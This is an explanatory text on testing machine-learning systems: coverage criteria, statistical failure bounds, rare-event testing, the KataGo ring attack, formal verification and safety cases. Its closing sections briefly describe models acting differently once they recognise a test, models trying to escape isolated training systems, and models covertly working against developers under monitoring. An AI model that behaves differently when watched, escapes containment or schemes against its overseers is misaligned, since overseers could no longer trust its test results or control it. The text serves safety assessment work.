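Unusual inputs can raise coverage under these criteria, but many of them are harmless. A photograph taken in fog may push some neurons outside their training range and so raise boundary coverage, although the network still recognises the car in it. Another photograph may get the wrong label while every neuron stays within its training range, so it adds nothing to boundary coverage. An input can even change the network's decision without switching any neuron on or off, as in the two-neuron example.

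Most faults also depend on combinations of neurons. Pei and colleagues illustrate the need for neuron coverage with a network that has one neuron for noses and another for the colour red. The network might mistake a clown with a red nose for a car, and ordinary test photographs would seldom show this because they rarely activate both neurons together. But neuron coverage counts each neuron separately, so a photograph of a face and one of a red car would cover both neurons without testing the network on the clown.

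Coverage criteria that require combinations of neurons quickly come to need too much computation. A layer of 1,000 neurons contains about 166 million groups of three, and each group has eight possible on-off states, which makes 1.3 billion targets. Ren and colleagues excluded two such criteria because the computation they need grows exponentially. Dividing each neuron's range into more sections takes less computation and gives finer-grained figures, but it still measures each neuron separately.

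Averaging activations can also hide errors. A Transformer calculates activations for every token, and Ren and colleagues averaged them over the whole text to save computation. If a misspelled word raises a neuron's activation by 2 on one token out of 20, the average rises by only 0.1. Measuring each token separately would preserve the change, but it would take more computation and might make harmless changes look larger.

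### Choosing varied tests

Researchers who defend coverage can reply that it was never meant to identify individual errors. A varied test suite is valuable because nobody knows in advance where the faults are, and the experiments on language models show that coverage usually detects variety. Guo and colleagues list selecting and prioritising tests among the main uses of coverage, along with generating tests and judging whether there are enough. People have to label most tests for a trained model, so a small but varied selection can save a lot of work.

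Suppose a team has 10,000 unlabelled photographs from a car's camera and can label only 200. If most of the photographs show a dry motorway in daylight, a random selection might contain only one or two taken in snow. A selection chosen to increase coverage would probably include more of the rare scenes. The team could then compare the network's answers with the labels to find the wrong ones, because coverage does not show whether an answer is correct.

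Photographs selected by coverage would not represent normal driving, so the team needs a random sample to estimate how often the network fails on the road. It should also compare coverage with simpler ways of finding varied photographs, such as grouping them by weather and time of day. The language-model experiments did not include such a comparison, so they do not show that measuring activity inside the network is worth the additional computation.

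Two test suites can cover the same neurons even if one activates a certain neuron once and the other a thousand times. Counting how many tests reach each target, as Usman and colleagues' tool does, can therefore provide more information than a single percentage. A low count may help the tester find a kind of input that is underrepresented in the suite.

Coverage is riskier as a reason to remove tests. Usman and colleagues suggest that a team can reduce a test set if a smaller one achieves the same coverage. But the network may still fail a test that adds no coverage, and in Yang and colleagues' experiment, such failures were not significantly less useful for retraining than those that added coverage. A team that wants a smaller suite should therefore keep every test that has exposed a failure, even if it adds no coverage.

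## What passing tests allow one to claim about safety

Coverage figures are a poor guide to faults, so a claim that a system is safe has to rest on the test results themselves. The usual argument starts from a system that has completed n runs without a violation. With 95% confidence, its violation rate is at most about 3/n, so it should fail in use no more often than that. The step from the test to real use depends on four premises:

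- The test inputs occur in the same proportions as in use.
- The runs are independent.
- The oracle detects every failure that matters.
- The system does not change after the test.

### Checking the premises

Engineers call the mix of inputs that a system meets in use its operational profile. Suppose a delivery robot fails on one in 10 trips in snow and one in 100,000 trips without it. It snows on one in 1,000 test trips, but on one in 20 trips in the city that buys the robot. The robot has a one in three chance of completing 10,000 test trips without a failure, which would put an upper bound of 0.03% on its failure rate. In the city, it would fail on 0.5% of trips, nearly 17 times the bound.

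Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, observed that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another. They knew of no way to use test results from one environment to predict reliability in another. Property-based testing libraries are designed to favour zeros and other awkward inputs, which makes test inputs differ more from those the system receives in use. This helps to find faults, but the resulting bound on failure probability applies only to inputs drawn from the generator.

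For a policy, the profile also depends on the policy's behavior. If the robot starts to cross roads more boldly, drivers will react differently, and traffic recorded around the earlier, more cautious version will no longer be representative.

Runs may not be independent even if each one has a new random seed. Suppose a driving policy completes 3,000 episodes without a crash, 100 on each of 30 simulated roads, and a certain fault would cause a crash every time on some roads and never on others. For that fault, the test contains only 30 independent draws, so it bounds the share of roads where the fault causes a crash at about 10%, not 0.1%.

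An oracle that detects only one failure in ten makes the bound ten times weaker, and the tester seldom knows what share of failures the oracle detects. A faulty simulator can also hide failures. The drone simulation allowed impossible turns, so more runs would only have made its collision rate of zero look more certain.

*Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) reviews the debate after two decades and observes that cheap computers have made very long simulated tests feasible. Confidence then depends more on whether the test program and its oracle are trustworthy. If there is a 1% chance that the test program cannot register a certain kind of failure, a billion runs with no recorded failure do not reduce that chance.

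The last premise fails whenever somebody repairs the system. A repair can introduce a new fault of any severity, and Littlewood and Strigini see no way to gain confidence in the repaired program except to run it for a long time without a failure. Retraining a network to repair one fault can change its other behaviour, so failure-free runs from before the repair are weak evidence about the new version. Giving a language-model agent a new prompt or tool also changes the system.

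### One failure in a million runs, or in a billion hours

To show with 95% confidence that a system fails at most once in a million runs, a tester needs about three million runs without a failure. At a minute each, they would take 5.7 years on one computer or just over two days on 1,000. A well-funded team with a good simulator could do this, but a team that has to test a physical robot could not. If the test plan allows for one failure, the number of runs needed rises to about 4.7 million.

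The requirement most often quoted for critical systems on civil aircraft is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. This is not excessive, because by Littlewood and Strigini's figures a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. But showing that a system meets the requirement using the 3/n bound would take three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 342,000 years on one machine.

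Two papers published in 1993 give the classic argument that testing alone cannot establish very low failure rates. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Its mean time to failure is ten billion hours, or about 1.14 million years. Even with 10,000 copies on test, the first failure would take 114 years on average to appear, and an estimate based on that single failure would be very uncertain.

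Littlewood and Strigini reach the same conclusion by asking what a person who starts with no knowledge of the failure rate should believe after t₀ hours without a failure. In their model, the probability that the system survives another t hours is:

R(t) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

If t equals t₀, the probability is one half, so a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of failing within the next 1,000. Establishing a median time to failure of a billion hours therefore requires a billion hours of operation without a failure.

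Repairing faults as testing finds them brings diminishing returns, because the faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first and the rare ones remain. Littlewood and Strigini analyse failures recorded during testing of a command-and-control system. Between the 40th and 130th failures, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. They also cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

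Butler and Finelli extrapolated the trend in one experimental program and found that developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aircraft target. Finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years.

They also identify an exception for systems that receive few inputs in use but can process them quickly in a test. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected wait for a failure at the target rate falls to 1.3 years. A flight-control program receives ten or more inputs a second, so it does not benefit. A loan model that makes separate decisions fits the exception better than a driving policy, if the oracle can check each decision equally fast.

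### Prior evidence

One reply to these arguments is that testers rarely start from complete ignorance. They may know that the design is simple or that earlier versions worked well. In the simplest form of Littlewood and Strigini's model, this prior evidence counts as b extra hours of failure-free testing, so after t₀ hours without a failure, the median time to failure is b + t₀. To claim a median of a million hours after a 1,000-hour test, the tester must already have had grounds for claiming 999,000, so the test supplies only a thousandth of the support for the claim.

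A good development record seldom justifies such a strong starting belief. If a method has met the target in all n of its previous projects, and nothing else is known about it, the estimated chance that it will succeed again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, the estimated chance that the next product will fall short is 1 in 12. The estimate also assumes that the new project resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini say there is no convincing way to measure how similar software projects are.

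Running two systems in parallel helps less than it seems to, because they tend to fail on the same cases. Suppose each of two networks misses one pedestrian in 1,000. If their errors were independent, both would miss the same pedestrian once in a million. But if all their errors fall among the 1% of pedestrians who are hardest to see, each network misses a tenth of that group, and both miss the same pedestrian once in 10,000, even if their errors within the group are independent. Experiments found that separately written programs often fail on the same inputs, and networks trained on the same photographs are even more likely to share weaknesses.

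In their later article, Littlewood and Strigini argue that careful checking supports a different claim, that a program probably contains no faults. This claim could suit a short environment program with precise rules, but not an image classifier, whose developers expect some wrong answers. Littlewood and Strigini also reject the common reading that their original paper set a fixed numerical limit on what anyone can show, because the limit depends on the system and the evidence available.

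### Testing rare situations more often

A tester who knows where failures are likely can concentrate the runs there. Suppose a car meets a pedestrian on an unlit road on one trip in 1,000. Three million random trips would contain about 3,000 such meetings, so the tester can simulate 3,000 meetings directly instead. If the car avoids the pedestrian every time, its failure rate in this situation is at most about 0.1%, so these meetings add at most about one failure per million trips.

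This reduces the number of clean runs needed by a factor of a thousand, but only for that situation. The other 99.9% of trips still need about three million clean runs, unless there is another reason to believe they are safe. The tester also needs to know how often the situation occurs. If it occurs on one trip in 100 rather than one in 1,000, the bound is ten times too low.

Splitting is a method for failures that develop gradually. The tester saves every run in which the car comes within ten metres of a pedestrian and restarts the simulation many times from those states. The runs that come within one metre supply the starting points for the last stage. If one run in 100 passes each of the three stages, ending in a collision, the overall probability is:

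1/100 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000

A few thousand runs per stage are enough for a useful estimate. But splitting will miss a failure that arrives without warning, such as a network that steers a car off the road when a particular sticker appears on a sign. Littlewood and Strigini similarly argue that software in general tends to fail on specific combinations of events rather than under gradually increasing stress.

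### Estimating the chance of an undiscovered fault

Another approach is to estimate from the test itself how much remains undiscovered. In *STADS*, published in 2018, Marcel Böhme adapts a method that ecologists use to estimate how many species they have not yet seen. The tester sorts inputs into "species", for example by the path that each one takes through the program. If f₁ is the number of species seen exactly once in n random inputs, then:

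chance that the next input belongs to a new species ≈ f₁/n

If 20 paths are each taken by only one of a million test inputs, the next input has about a one in 50,000 chance of taking a new path. If every remaining bug lies on a new path, the chance that the next input reveals a bug is no higher. When a testing campaign has found no bugs, Böhme calls the chance that the next input reveals one the campaign's residual risk. A team can decide in advance to stop testing when the estimate falls below an acceptable level.

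The formula assumes that every input comes from the same distribution. Many fuzzers instead build on earlier inputs that reached new code, so the chance of a discovery can rise during the search. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) shows that the ordinary estimates are then substantially too low and proposes corrected ones.

The choice of species is a bigger problem for trained networks. If the tester uses paths through the source code, all inputs belong to one species, so the estimate drops to zero after the second input even if both answers were wrong. If the tester uses activation patterns, nearly every photograph may have its own pattern, and the estimate stays close to one. Residual-risk estimates therefore suit training code and simulators much better than they suit networks. They also describe the next test input, so a claim about the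 system in use still requires the operational profile.

### Failures found by searching

Search-based tests select inputs that seem likely to cause a failure. One of the CARLA driving policies crashed from 4.7% of the start states altered by MDPFuzz, but that percentage does not estimate how often the policy crashes in ordinary traffic. A better fuzzer would produce a higher percentage for the same policy.

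Crashes found by a search prove that the policy has faults. To find out how often those faults cause failures in operation, the tester needs a random sample from the operational profile or an estimate of how often similar situations occur. A search that finds no crashes does not bound the failure rate either, because it may have missed the situations in which the policy fails.

Zolfagharian (2024) concludes in *Safety and Reliability of DRL Agents Through Testing and Safety Monitoring* that no testing method can be guaranteed to find every violation. His thesis therefore combines STARLA, a genetic search tool, with SMARLA, which monitors the agent's Q-values during operation to try to predict violations before they happen.

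### A findable weakness in superhuman Go programs

A system can perform extremely well on average and still have a weakness that an opponent can find. KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go better than any human, is a clear example. In 2023, Wang, Gleave and colleagues reported in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that they had trained another program specifically to beat KataGo, and that it won more than 97% of their games when KataGo ran at superhuman settings.

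The adversary won by getting KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then surrounding the ring, rather than by playing Go well. KataGo did not respond to the danger until it was too late. The same trick worked against other strong Go programs, and human experts could learn it and win consistently without help from a computer.

Strong players have little reason to play this way against each other, so even millions of ordinary games might not have exposed the weakness. A bound calculated from those games could be correct for ordinary opponents but useless against someone trying to make the program fail. To assess safety against such an opponent, the tester needs to know whether a weakness exists and how hard it is to find.

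The weakness was hard to fix. In 2024, Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* and trained new adversaries against each.

| Defence | Games won by a newly trained adversary |
|---|---|
| Training on hand-made positions that contain the ring attack | 91% |
| Repeatedly finding new attacks and training against them | 81% |
| Replacing the usual image-style network with a Transformer | 78% |

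Some of the defences worked against known attacks, so a test that only repeated those attacks would have passed. Most of the new adversaries' reliable attacks were again variations on the ring. After repairing a policy, a tester should therefore replay the old failures and also run a new search against the repaired version.

A model that can tell a test from real use may behave differently once the test is over. OpenAI reports that models' awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of alignment tests, citing evidence on two models from 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and o3.

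### What formal verification adds

Formal verification can prove that a property holds for every input in a stated region, whereas testing checks only a sample. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes the two by this guarantee. With the strongest form of guarantee, a verification tool either proves the property or returns a counterexample.

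The two-neuron loan network described earlier has h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), and it approves an applicant when y = h₁ − h₂ is above zero. The claim to check is that it approves every applicant with x₁ between 0.85 and 0.95 and x₂ between 0.35 and 0.45. Both neurons are on throughout this region, so y = 1 − 2x₂. The lowest value of y is 0.1, which proves the claim for every point in the region.

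For larger networks, tools often save time by calculating a range for each neuron separately. Here, h₁ lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and h₂ between 0.2 and 0.4, so y is at least 0.4 − 0.4 = 0. This bound is not quite enough to prove approval, because it combines the lowest h₁ with the highest h₂, although no single applicant produces both. If the tool halves the region at x₁ = 0.9 and repeats the calculation, y is at least 0.05 in each half and the proof succeeds.

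Each cut creates more regions to check. Halving the range of every pixel in a 784-pixel image once would create 2^784 regions, so tools have to choose their cuts carefully. Huang, Kroening and colleagues describe verifying even simple properties as computationally hard, and in 2018 exact methods worked only on small networks. Later tools such as α,β-CROWN can prove some properties of networks with millions of parameters, usually for small changes to one input.

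A proof still depends on the specification, and for many tasks nobody can write a complete specification. For example, no formula describes every photograph that contains a pedestrian. Testers instead verify that small changes to a particular photograph leave the network's answer unchanged. The proof doesn't cover photographs that differ by more than those small changes, and if the original answer was wrong, the proof shows only that the network stays wrong after every such change.

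Another limit is that proofs about single decisions within stated ranges of inputs do not rule out crashes, which can result from a whole series of decisions. In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved several properties of networks for the aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu. One was that, within a stated range of positions and speeds, a network does not advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. MDPFuzz still found 136 crashes when it tested networks for the same system in simulation.

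Proving that no crash can occur would also require a formal model of the aircraft, the sensors and the other pilot. Littlewood and Strigini call this the more fundamental problem with proofs, because a proof applies to a description of the product and its environment, and that description may be wrong. Engineers of physical structures can compensate for such errors by building in extra strength, but software often has no such margin.

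### Test results in safety cases

Since neither tests nor proofs are enough alone, developers of critical systems often combine evidence from both in a safety case. The UK AI Safety Institute defines this as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment. Anthropic used that definition when it sketched arguments for its own future models. It considered a mathematical guarantee of real-world safety probably infeasible, and proposed that a safety case should ideally bound the probability of catastrophe. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that safety cases have a long history in safety-critical industries, but that the debate about using them for the most advanced AI systems is still young.

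Older standards acknowledge the limits of testing but don't resolve them. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at its strictest safety level, while recognising that such tests can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability. Littlewood and Strigini criticise DO-178B, the forerunner of the current aviation guideline. In their paraphrase, it demands a very low failure probability but accepts other, insufficient evidence because nobody can prove that the software meets that demand. Some engineers instead defend the guideline because such proof is infeasible.

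Newer aviation guidance deals more directly with whether the tests resemble use. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency calls its approach to machine learning "learning assurance." Its 2024 guidance asks developers to define the conditions in which a model will operate, show that their data represents those conditions, and verify the trained model on data kept separate from training. These steps support the first premise, but they do not make up for running three million tests when three billion are needed.

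In September 2026, OpenAI set out guidelines for reinforcement-learning training in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the company treats safety cases as "an aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is difficult to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines recommend measuring how often models recognise that they are being tested, and setting thresholds above which developers must not proceed. They also call for isolated training environments, live monitoring and tamper-proof records of what agents do, so that the safety case does not rest on test results alone.

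OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) reports that the company has introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model advances to the next stage. During training, OpenAI relies heavily on isolation and monitoring because it cannot yet fully rely on the model's alignment. Teams of its strongest models try to break out of the isolated systems. This is search-based testing, so a successful escape proves that the isolation has a gap, but failed attempts cannot be used to estimate the escape rate.

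OpenAI has also agreed to outside assessments that complement its safety cases. According to thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, one of the four organisations involved, Apollo Research, will assess whether models could covertly work against their developers. It will examine four claims:

- Training did not reward such behaviour.
- Strong evaluations and deliberate attempts to provoke it do not produce it.
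- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

Only the second claim rests directly on test results. Records of real work can support the third, which reduces the problem of models recognising a test, but those records cover only the tasks that OpenAI's employees have given the models so far. These records are also useful only if the monitors would have detected an attempt, so the third claim depends on the fourth.
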